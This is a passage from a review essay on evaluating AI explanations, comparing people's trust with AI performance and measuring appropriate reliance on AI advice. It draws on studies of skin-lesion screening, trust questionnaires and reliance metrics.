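| Teaching | The person's own performance on a later task | Learning to make predictions about blood alcohol | 0.71 |
| Calibrating reliance | The performance of person and AI together | Judging incomes with an AI's advice | 0.67 |
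| Recommending action | Whether the person follows the advice, multiplied by the benefit if they do | Rating plans for overturning a loan refusal | 0.51 |
| Engagement | Use of the system, such as time spent or suggestions followed | Rating the likelihood of seeing a recommended film | 0.76 |

The overall average was 0.65. GPT-5 mini came closest to the human results, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B was furthest away, at 0.31. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Claude 4.8 Opus scored 0.61.

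Kenny and colleagues compare rankings because a model can give the wrong scores and still put explanations in the right order. Suppose people rate two explanations 5.0 and 4.0 on average, and a model rates them 6.5 and 5.2. The model's ratings are 1.5 and 1.2 points too high, but these errors differ by only 0.3, which is too small to reverse a gap of one point. If the human averages were 5.0 and 4.8, errors that differed by 0.3 could reverse the order. Across 26 comparisons, the models' rankings tended to match people's more often when the gap between the human averages was larger. The method is therefore least dependable when a researcher wants to know which of two similar explanations is better.

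The correlations are also less impressive than they look. Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, so swapping two adjacent ones reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.5, and a random order gives a positive correlation half the time. The human rankings are uncertain too. In the teaching study, people scored 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 per cent in the three conditions, but Kenny and colleagues treated this order as fixed when they calculated the uncertainty of their results. The loan test checked only that models, like people, were less willing to follow plans that required larger changes. It did not compare the models' ratings with human ratings of the same plans.

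Kenny and colleagues excluded a second reliance task, matching biographies to professions, from their main analysis. The models did so well without advice that there was little room for an explanation to help. This problem will probably grow as models improve, because a model standing in for a person who needs help has to make mistakes where that person would.

Sustained engagement can't be measured in a model that answers a single prompt, because it involves using a system for months. The engagement test asked models to imagine having seven dollars and a free evening, and to rate how likely they would be to see a film. Kenny and colleagues point to research in which intentions correlate with behaviour, but a stated intention to see one film is very different from months of use.

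The models may also read explanations more closely than people do. Many of the prompts included an instruction to reason step by step before answering. This resembles the think-aloud study, in which people who had to talk through their decisions did not show the preferences of people who simply decided. If the effort of reading determines which explanations people use, a model that reads everything could favour explanations that busy people skip.

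Trust calibration is also difficult to measure because averages can hide large individual errors. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) finds that giving language models richer descriptions of the people they imitate does not make the models accurate about individuals. Kenny and colleagues also caution that repeated answers from one model do not reproduce the differences between people.

Kenny and colleagues' benchmark does not include well-being or the loss of skill over time. A model could fill in a stress questionnaire as a nurse might, but its answers would be predictions that researchers would have to check against real nurses' answers. Few studies of explanations have measured well-being, so researchers have little data for that check. Kenny and colleagues suggest using models to compare many candidate explanations and then testing the best ones on people, and they do not expect models to replace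 user testing. Their approach seems reasonable for finding large differences in immediate responses.

### Decision performance as the main test

This evidence gives some support to Guo and colleagues' view that an explanation is valuable insofar as it improves decisions. They argue that tests of self-reported understanding and of people's ability to predict a model's output are only weakly connected to what explanations are for. If a hospital introduces explanations so that doctors miss fewer tumours, it should count missed tumours. Buçinca and colleagues argue that ratings should complement measures of performance, not replace them.

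Guo and colleagues' method can also help to distinguish two reasons an explanation might fail, which a satisfaction score cannot do. The first step is to calculate, as in the biopsy example, the most that anyone could gain from the data. The second is to work out from doctors' existing decisions how much of that gain they miss. The third is to measure in an experiment how much the explanation changes their results. If doctors already use nearly all the information, even an excellent explanation will hardly improve their decisions. If they miss a lot and the explanation still does not help, its design or the way doctors use it is probably at fault.

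Most explanations do poorly on this test. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles, all using tasks with right and wrong answers. It excluded studies in which people only predicted a model's output. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how widely participants' scores vary) compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If one standard deviation were ten percentage points, AI advice with explanations would add about five points, and the explanations would account for about one of them.

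Even that one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common flaws were not describing how participants had been assigned to groups and excluding people afterwards. In the comparison with unexplained advice, the average effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, and this correlation cannot prove that the flaws caused the larger effects. But the studies with a low risk of bias give little reason to expect a typical explanation to make decisions more accurate. The type of explanation also made no significant difference.

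Explanations can change people's behaviour even when their average effect on accuracy is close to zero. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Average accuracy did not improve, but people took longer to decide and their decision times varied more.

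Haag acknowledges that accuracy leaves out decision time, mental effort, trust calibration, confidence and long-term learning. It makes sense to test decisions first, because a pleasant explanation that leads to worse diagnoses is a bad one. But these results suggest that many explanations will lead to equally accurate decisions, and the choice between them then depends on their other effects on users.

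## Trust compared with performance in skin-lesion screening

To find out whether people trust an AI as much as it deserves, researchers need to compare people's trust with the AI's performance on the cases those people saw. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Apps that assess photographs of moles are already on the market, so people with no medical training have to decide how far to believe them.

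### What the participants saw

Ventura and colleagues recruited 418 adults in the UK and showed each of them 15 photographs of skin lesions. Some lesions were melanomas, a dangerous form of skin cancer, and the others were harmless moles. The participants had to judge the AI's prediction for each photograph rather than make a diagnosis themselves.

The display came from a research tool that Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues presented in *SkinSplain* (2025). It showed a melanoma score from 0 to 100 next to the photograph, with higher numbers meaning that cancer was more likely. A reliability score, also from 0 to 100, indicated how well the photograph fit the model's training data, based on whether the model processed it consistently with similar images from that data. A low reliability score is a reason for caution even when the melanoma score looks decisive. A saliency map coloured the most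 influential parts of the image, and an expert's outline marked the lesion.

These signals could conflict. In one example the melanoma score was 98 and the coloured area overlapped the expert's outline by 90 per cent, but the reliability score was only 11. Ventura and colleagues deliberately included such conflicts. They assigned each participant one of five packages of 15 cases. Every package included at least one false alarm, one missed melanoma and one confident but wrong prediction. The participants never learned the true diagnoses.

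For each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. Everyone earned £7.20, and the tenth of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn another £1.50. The bonus gave people a reason to pay attention without rewarding them for trusting more or less. They also filled in a 30-statement questionnaire about trust in the system before and after the 15 cases.

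Before the task, each participant received one of five introductions to the system. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw examples in which the AI was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned about a limitation: rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction a great deal, even though the lesion is the same. Katzke and colleagues show how this happens. When they blurred an image of a harmless lesion and changed its brightness, the model's attention to irrelevant marks outside the lesion rose or fell.

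### The calibration gap

The simplest measure of trust calibration is the calibration gap, which is trust minus performance, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

gap = T − P

A positive gap means that a person trusts the system too much, and a negative gap means too little. The absolute gap, |T − P|, measures only the size of the mismatch. Both are useful, because signed gaps can cancel out when averaged. If one user has a gap of +0.2 and another −0.2, the signed gaps average zero although neither user is well calibrated, while the absolute gaps average 0.2.

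Averages can also hide differences within one person's ratings. Suppose an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases. Clara rates her trust at 0.7 every time. Daniel rates his at 0.9 in the seven cases where the AI is right and at 0.3 in the three where it is wrong. When the gap is calculated for a single case, performance is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong.

| Measure | Clara | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
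| Average trust | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Average signed gap | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Average absolute gap, case by case | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Average rating of right answers minus average rating of wrong ones | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Clara and Daniel are both almost perfectly calibrated by the average signed gap, but Clara's ratings don't help her decide which three answers to reject. If the AI can only answer "cancer" or "not cancer", Daniel could reverse every answer he rates below 0.5 and get all ten cases right.

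The case-by-case absolute gap is also flawed. Someone who rates every case at 1.0 would average 0.30, a lower and therefore better score than Clara's 0.42, even though Clara is right about the AI's overall accuracy and this person badly overestimates it. Squaring each gap before averaging, as in the Brier score for weather forecasts, corrects this. Daniel then scores 0.03, Clara scores 0.21, and the person with total trust scores 0.30.

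Ventura and colleagues compared people's average ratings with the AI's performance over a whole package or the whole system, so their main results are about the average gap, on which Clara and Daniel look the same. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate whether participants rated the wrong predictions lower than the right ones. That would be more useful than the average gap to anyone deciding whether to see a doctor about a particular mole.

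### Introductions, experience and case packages

Oddly, people who had seen the introduction disclosing that a blurred photograph can mislead the AI reported more trust in it. They rated their trust at about 0.73 on average, compared with 0.67 for people who had seen no examples. They may have given the system credit for candour, or they may simply have felt better informed.

The comparison cannot separate these possibilities because the limitation group also saw two example predictions. The group that saw the same kinds of examples without the limitation is a better comparison, and its trust did not differ significantly from the limitation group's. The evidence for Ventura and colleagues' hypothesis about disclosing limitations is weak, although they consider it partly confirmed. The gap between trust and the AI's performance differed significantly between the limitation group and the group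 with no examples on only three of the six performance measures. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference.

Calibration did not visibly improve with experience either. Trust fell by about 0.002 per case, or roughly 0.03 over the whole task, and this small decline was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the introductions. They also tried to model how calibration changed from case to case but could not get reliable estimates.

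This result provides little evidence about what people can learn from experience, because the participants never found out whether a lesion was cancerous. They could learn from the AI's mistakes only if they spotted them unaided, and their only training was a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma. By contrast, a dermatologist gets biopsy results, and someone who uses a forecasting tool for weeks can see whether its forecasts come true.

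The study's largest figures are for the packages. The table gives the percentage of variance in people's scores (how much the scores differ from one another) that the package and the introduction explained. The figures for the gap are averages over the six performance measures.

| Score | Rating itself: package | Rating itself: introduction | Calibration gap: package | Calibration gap: introduction |
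|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after the task | 0.2 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 1.5 |
| Case-by-case trust | 6.4 | 5.4 | 30.6 | 3.2 |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8 | 5.0 | 33.1 | 3.1 |

The package explained about 31 per cent of the variance in the gap for case-by-case trust, and the introduction about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to notice how good the predictions in their package were, and that the cases people see matter more than what they hear beforehand.

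However, most of that 31 per cent could result simply from subtracting the AI's accuracy from people's trust. Suppose the AI is right in 12 of 15 cases in one package and 6 of 15 in another, but nobody notices the difference and everyone rates their trust at 0.7. The gap is then −0.1 for everyone with the better package and +0.3 for everyone with the worse one, so the package explains all the variance in the gap. If people had noticed the difference and adjusted their trust perfectly, every gap would be zero and the package would explain nothing. A package can therefore explain much of the variance in the gap because people didn't adjust their trust to the AI's accuracy.

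The ratings are better evidence of what people noticed. In them, the package explained 6.4 per cent of the variance in trust and the introduction 5.4 per cent, a very small difference. The 6.4 per cent shows only that trust varied between packages, which could happen if some contained more alarming scores. It does not show that trust was higher where the AI was more often right.

### The choice of benchmark

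To calculate a gap, researchers also have to decide what counts as performance. Suppose five of the 15 photographs in a package show melanomas. The AI flags seven photographs as melanoma and is right about four, so it misses one melanoma and raises three false alarms. A participant's average trust is 0.70.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all 15 predictions that were right | 0.73 | −0.03 |
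| Precision | Share of the seven flagged lesions that were melanomas | 0.57 | +0.13 |
| Recall | Share of the five melanomas that the AI flagged | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| F1 score | A combination of precision and recall | 0.67 | +0.03 |

The same person's trust is well calibrated when compared with accuracy, too high when compared with precision and too low when compared with recall. None of these benchmarks is right for every user. Someone whose mole the AI has flagged needs to know how often such warnings are correct, which is precision, while someone whose mole it has called harmless needs to know how often that reassurance is correct. In this example the reassurance is correct in seven cases out of eight, but the table doesn't include this figure.

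In the study, whether trust matched performance depended on the benchmark. Average case-by-case trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the packages under any of the five introductions, but it did differ from all the other benchmarks. The questionnaire scores were closest to recall. Participants were probably not responding to recall, since they never learned which lesions were melanomas and so could not know how many the AI had missed. The averages were near 0.7, so they would match any benchmark that happened to be near 0.7, and Ventura and colleagues suspect that these matches are coincidences.

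Researchers also have to choose whether to compare trust with the system's accuracy on the 15 cases or with its usual accuracy. The introduction told participants how accurate the system was overall, but Ventura and colleagues had selected some of the cases for being difficult or contradictory. A participant who believed the stated figure and received a package on which the system did worse than usual would look over-trusting compared with its accuracy on that package, but well calibrated compared with its overall accuracy. The system's usual accuracy is the better guide for a decision about the next photograph, provided that the photograph is of the kind on which the developers tested the system.

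### Whether the sliders measured trust

The participants gave nearly the same answers on all three sliders. Their trust ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with their trustworthiness ratings and 0.87 with their accuracy ratings. Ventura and colleagues merged the trust and trustworthiness ratings into one and concluded that people may not be able to tell the concepts apart without guidance.

The set-up may have encouraged this. Only the accuracy estimate could earn a bonus, so people had good reason to work it out first and reuse it for the other sliders. They also had nothing at stake, because the moles belonged to strangers, so the sliders probably recorded how accurate people thought the AI was.

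An estimate of the AI's accuracy has an advantage over a trust rating because it is in the same units as the AI's actual accuracy. If someone estimates 70 per cent and the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, they have overestimated its accuracy by ten percentage points. A trust rating of 70 out of 100 can't be compared with accuracy in this way.

The problem is worse for the questionnaire, the Trust in AI Scale, on which people rate statements from 1 to 5. Ventura and colleagues converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1 to compare them with performance. Someone who chooses the fourth option every time scores 0.75, but there is no reason to equate that score with an AI being right in 75 of 100 cases. Researchers can use the questionnaire to find out whether one group trusts a system more than another does, but they need other evidence to tell whether either group trusts it too much.

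Subtracting a percentage from a questionnaire score can be a mistake even when the questionnaire is a sound measure of an attitude. The questionnaire here was carefully built. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* describes cutting 57 statements to 30 after testing them on 883 people, then confirming the structure with another 1,204. The statements cover ability, integrity, transparency, lack of bias and vigilance, as well as trust in general.

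Trust also seems to reflect the person at least as much as the system. Each additional point on a five-point measure of people's general tendency to trust AI went with a score about 0.09 higher on the Trust in AI Scale, which is more than the difference between any two introductions. For the case-by-case ratings, the increase was about 0.03.

### What validation studies found

Most researchers use an older questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has several names, including "the Jian scale". People use a 1-to-7 scale to rate seven favourable statements, such as "The system is reliable", and five unfavourable ones, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually reverse the scores on the unfavourable statements and average all 12, treating distrust as simply the opposite of trust.

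In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other, for example by claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000 or by apparently not slowing down for a pedestrian.

The scale easily detected the failures. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not, while distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81. But the ratings did not fit a single scale from distrust to trust. A statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, although it missed the researchers' target on one of the three main measures of fit. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, compared with about −0.95 in the original work by Jian and colleagues,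 which is close to a perfect negative correlation.

Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately and never combine them. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave people written descriptions of AI systems that had performed well or badly, or had treated users fairly or unfairly. They too found two factors, but the 12 statements were so consistent with one another that the researchers consider the overall score fit for use. They also produced a three-statement version, about confidence, reliability and trust, which distinguished good systems from bad ones about as well as the full scale did.

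The statement "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both factors in their first study. It is awkward for research on calibration because the usual scoring treats wariness as a lack of trust, even though anyone using an AI that is wrong in three cases out of ten should be a little wary of it.

### Whether distrust is a separate factor

The argument for measuring trust and distrust separately is that a person can have reasons for both. Scharowski and colleagues describe someone who happily uses a chatbot to write poems but always checks the scientific references it supplies. A middling score on a single scale would not distinguish this person from a newcomer who has no opinion yet. Some theorists also link trust to calm and hope, and distrust to fear and suspicion. The video experiment gives this some support. Good mood correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and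 bad mood was more closely related to distrust than to trust.

The example of poems and references doesn't really require two scales, though. The person trusts the chatbot for one task and distrusts it for another, so a researcher could capture the difference by asking one question about each task. A more convincing case for two scales would be someone who both trusts and distrusts the same answer.

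The two factors could also be an effect of wording, since the distrust statements are the negatively worded ones. Scharowski and Perrig (2023) explain in *Distrust in (X)AI* how this could happen. A participant who stops reading and ticks 5 for every statement agrees both that the system is reliable and that it is deceptive. So might a careful participant with no strong opinion, or one who misunderstands "underhanded". Such answers make the two sets of statements look less opposed, so the statistical analysis produces two factors. Earlier research suggests that this can happen even if only one participant in ten is careless. Researchers have found the same pattern in a questionnaire on how easy software is to use, although nobody thinks that usability and its opposite are separate things.

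A newer questionnaire has the same ambiguity. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, gave 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms and an AI's advice on whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor or wait. Two factors again fitted better than one, but they correlated at −0.84, so they were nearly opposites. All the distrust statements were again negative, such as "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account". Measuring mood does not resolve the ambiguity either, because people who readily agree with unpleasant words about a system may also do so with unpleasant words about how they feel.

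An experiment could separate the explanations by including distrust statements with favourable wording and trust statements with unfavourable wording. If the statements still grouped by meaning, there would be much stronger evidence that distrust is a separate factor. Until then, it is safer to report both scores, since readers can calculate the combined score from them. Having two factors would also complicate the calibration gap, because it would no longer be obvious which score to subtract performance from.

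Kopka and colleagues also criticise the older scales because statements such as "The system is dependable" describe the system, and so measure how trustworthy people think it is. Their own questionnaire is about following one particular piece of advice, with statements such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". Among the 146 people who had initially disagreed with the AI, switching to its advice had a correlation of 0.35 with the new trust score and 0.24 with the Jian scale. Their uncertainty ranges overlap a great deal, so the new scale may not be any better. Both correlations are low, so trust scores are again a poor substitute for observing whether people follow advice.

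### Monitoring the gap during use

A system that could calculate the gap while someone is working could warn them as soon as their trust became too high or too low. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that attempts this. At every step, it estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1, and subtracts one from the other. If the gap is larger than a threshold, it reports over-trust or under-trust and displays a message. The researchers set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

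The trust estimate depends mainly on whether users accept the chatbot's answers, and only about 15 per cent on ratings, so it mixes trust with reliance. A hidden researcher provided the evidence for the performance estimate by inserting flaws into some answers and labelling how serious they were. Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 steps.

For one participant with no legal training, the gap (trust minus estimated trustworthiness) began at −0.267, which the chatbot classed as under-trust. When the researcher inserted a flaw, the estimate of trustworthiness fell and the gap shrank to −0.072, although the participant's trust had not changed. The participant's trust then rose, taking the gap to +0.146. After the researcher inserted a second flaw, the chatbot calculated a gap of +0.384 before the participant had seen the flawed answer. That figure suggested serious over-trust, but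 the gap fell to +0.158 once the participant had read and rated the answer.

Ding and colleagues took their first estimate of trustworthiness, 0.925, from the language model's score on a general knowledge test. Their first estimate of users' trust, from a questionnaire, averaged 0.66. All 15 sessions were therefore wrongly classed as "under-trust" before anyone had asked the chatbot a question, even though the participants had described themselves as fairly willing to trust it. The under-trust message said that the system performs well in general and that people could rely on it. A poor benchmark could lead a monitor to encourage unwarranted trust.

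The thresholds did not work as intended either. The gap exceeded them in 103 of the 144 steps, and least often in the legal tasks, where the monitor should have been most sensitive. The user's estimated trust did not change in 16 of the 25 cases when the researcher made an answer worse. The messages had little effect. The user's estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of the 26 steps when the chatbot reported over-trust and displayed only its standard warning to check the output.

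The study had 15 participants, and a researcher chose when to intervene, so these figures describe the prototype, not people in general. They do show that the same gap can have different causes, which call for different responses. A reading of +0.2 can come from a user who has become too trusting, an AI that has just made a mistake, or two scales that were never comparable. Ding and colleagues want the next version to record the evidence behind both estimates and to report no calibration state until it has some evidence about the task the person is doing.

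## Measures of appropriate reliance

A calibration gap is calculated by subtracting a percentage from a measure of attitude, which makes sense only if the two share a scale. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting what people do with an AI's advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to do this.

People's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system only loosely predict how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between the two, which means the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

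### Counting switches and refusals

In this method, a person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Without the initial answer, a researcher can't tell whether the advice changed the person's answer or confirmed it. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between a mistake someone makes because of the AI's advice and one they would have made anyway.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for the usual measures:

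- Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions
- Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct switches ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct refusals ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

The agreement and switch fractions measure reliance regardless of whether the advice was good, while RAIR and RSR measure whether the reliance was appropriate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that RAIR and RSR would ideally both equal 1. Someone who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, so neither figure is very informative on its own.

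Suppose people in an experiment judge 100 old loan applications with known outcomes. A typical participant initially agrees with the AI on 60 of them, and both are right on 50 of these and wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40, of which the AI gets 25 right and the person 15. The table shows the results with two explanations, assuming that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

| Outcome | Explanation A | Explanation B |
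|---|---|---|
| Correct switches (of 25) | 20 | 23 |
| Correct refusals (of 15) | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong switches (of 15) | 9 | 12 |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Switch fraction | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on the 40 disagreements | 65% | 65% |

People who see explanation B correct three more of their own mistakes than people who see explanation A, but they also abandon three more right answers. These changes cancel out in the accuracy score, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would miss that people over-rely on the AI more with explanation B.

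The tie in accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right in only 15 of the 40 disagreements and people kept accepting right and wrong advice at the same rates, their accuracy would be 55 per cent with explanation A and 47 per cent with explanation B. A bank that expects to use its model on new kinds of applicant, for whom it may be right less often, therefore has a reason to prefer explanation A.

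Real explanations can involve a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had a RAIR 0.3 to 32.9 per cent higher than that of people who saw only feature-based explanations. Their RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 per cent lower than that of people who saw no explanation. These ranges establish the direction of the effects but are too wide to show their size with much precision.

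A better overall score for appropriate reliance doesn't show that people have become better judges of advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference.

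### What the counts miss

RAIR and RSR can be based on very few answers. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions in batches of six, and the AI's advice was wrong on two questions in each batch. A person's RSR for a batch could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it was undefined for anyone who initially got both of those questions wrong. Each question had four options, so a person and the AI could disagree and both be wrong. RAIR and RSR exclude these cases, but accuracy on initial disagreements includes them.

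The measures helped He and colleagues notice that a tutorial showing people their mistakes can have opposite effects on different groups. People who overestimated their own performance relied too little on the AI, and the tutorial seemed to improve their reliance, though not significantly. Among people who had underestimated themselves, appropriate reliance became significantly worse after the tutorial.

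Asking people for an initial answer may also change the reliance that researchers want to measure. He et al. cite an experiment in which people over-relied on the AI less when they had to answer before seeing its advice. Any study that calculates RAIR and RSR has to ask for an initial answer, so it may find less over-reliance than would occur in an office where the advice appears at once.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI initially agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. In the loan example, this removes 60 of the 100 decisions, including ten that both got wrong. The AI's agreement may have discouraged the person from checking those ten again.

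Counting how often people agree with an AI can miss changes in how much they check its answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight medical questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the words the model was uncertain about made people agree with it more. Showing its uncertainty about each reasoning step did not increase agreement, but people did fewer web searches and followed fewer links to check the answer.

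### Three definitions in 22 studies

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, selected from 729 search results. They found three definitions in use. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, measuring only whether people ended up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Another ten took the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced. The remaining two took the dominance view, measuring whether the AI's influence improved or worsened the decision. The table shows how each view classifies the main outcomes.

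| Own answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
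| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The labels can mislead. Under the dominance view, replacing a wrong answer with the AI's correct one counts as "beneficial over-reliance", although most people would call it taking good advice.

The percentages are not comparable either. With explanation A, the traditional view gives an over-reliance rate of 76 per cent, because people end up with 19 of the AI's 25 wrong answers, including ten they had already chosen themselves. Counting only the 15 cases in which the person was right at first gives 60 per cent (9 of 15). Raees and Papangelis divide the same nine mistakes by all 40 disagreements, which gives 22.5 per cent. A reader comparing over-reliance rates from different papers could easily conclude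 that people behaved differently when the rates were only calculated differently.

Attempts to improve reliance had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis classify the effect as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. The methods that helped included second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which means designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept advice. Feature-based and example-based explanations generally had no effect. This tally does not account for the size and quality of the studies, but it is consistent with the tiny average benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis.

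Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. When crowd workers switch answers may be a poor guide to when professionals would, so measuring behaviour doesn't solve the problem that Buçinca and colleagues found with stand-in tasks. The studies also tended to measure single interactions and rarely measured whether people lost skill or control over their work.

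### Following the AI too often or in the wrong cases

All these counts score a choice by its outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, consider this a mistake. Suppose the AI has a 90 per cent chance of being right on a certain kind of case and the person has a 60 per cent chance. Following the AI is the sensible choice every time, yet the usual counts record over-reliance whenever the person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They also treat a close call the same as an obvious blunder.

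Guo, Wu and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability γ that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The appropriate level of reliance is the γ that a perfectly rational decision-maker would have with the same information. Guo and Hullman, two members of this team, later used the same kind of comparison for the biopsy example in *Explanations are a Means to an End*.

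In the loan experiment, suppose that 28 of the 40 disagreements concern applicants with ordinary incomes and 12 concern applicants with unusual incomes. The AI is right about 22 of the ordinary applicants. It is right about only 3 of the unusual ones, and the person is right about the other 9. Someone who knew this would follow the AI for ordinary applicants and their own judgment for unusual ones. They would get 31 of the 40 right, compared with 25 if they always followed the AI.

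The ideal decision-maker thus follows the AI in 28 disagreements. People who see explanation A follow it in 29, close to the ideal number, but often in the wrong cases. People who see explanation B follow it in 35. Even someone who knew exactly where the AI does well would have to accept its advice on seven unusual applicants to follow it that often.

| Quantity | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
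| Best possible score (R) | 31 | 31 |
| Best possible score at the observed rate of following the AI (Rᵐ) | 30.5 | 27.5 |
| Actual score (B) | 26 | 26 |
| Score from always following the AI (R₀) | 25 | 25 |
| Reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀) | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Both are fractions of the largest possible gain from combining the person's judgement with the AI's. The two explanations lead to the same score but need different improvements. Explanation A should do more to help people recognise the applicants the AI misjudges. People who see explanation B follow the AI too often, and might benefit from learning how accurate it is. Guo, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a change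 meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

They reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better at this that always following its advice beat the average score in every group. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the participants' own judgements. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to showing that people and AI can do better together.

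Another experiment used questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations had not improved performance, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance was the cause. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this barely reduced their performance. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions. A designer who accepted the original diagnosis might have tried to make people more sceptical in general, with little benefit.

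In the last experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This supports the suspicion that asking for an initial answer changes how people rely on an AI.

The size of these losses depends on how researchers estimate the ideal score. Almost every hotel review or test question is unique, so researchers cannot tell from the data how often the AI is right in cases just like it. For their main results, Guo, Wu and colleagues assumed the ideal decision-maker could have predicted the observed outcomes, which overstates what participants could have achieved. They also repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious estimate, and reached the same conclusions.

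Their method also assumes a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. It doesn't yet cover someone who hears two estimates of a house price and settles on a figure in between.

### Whether participants could have known better

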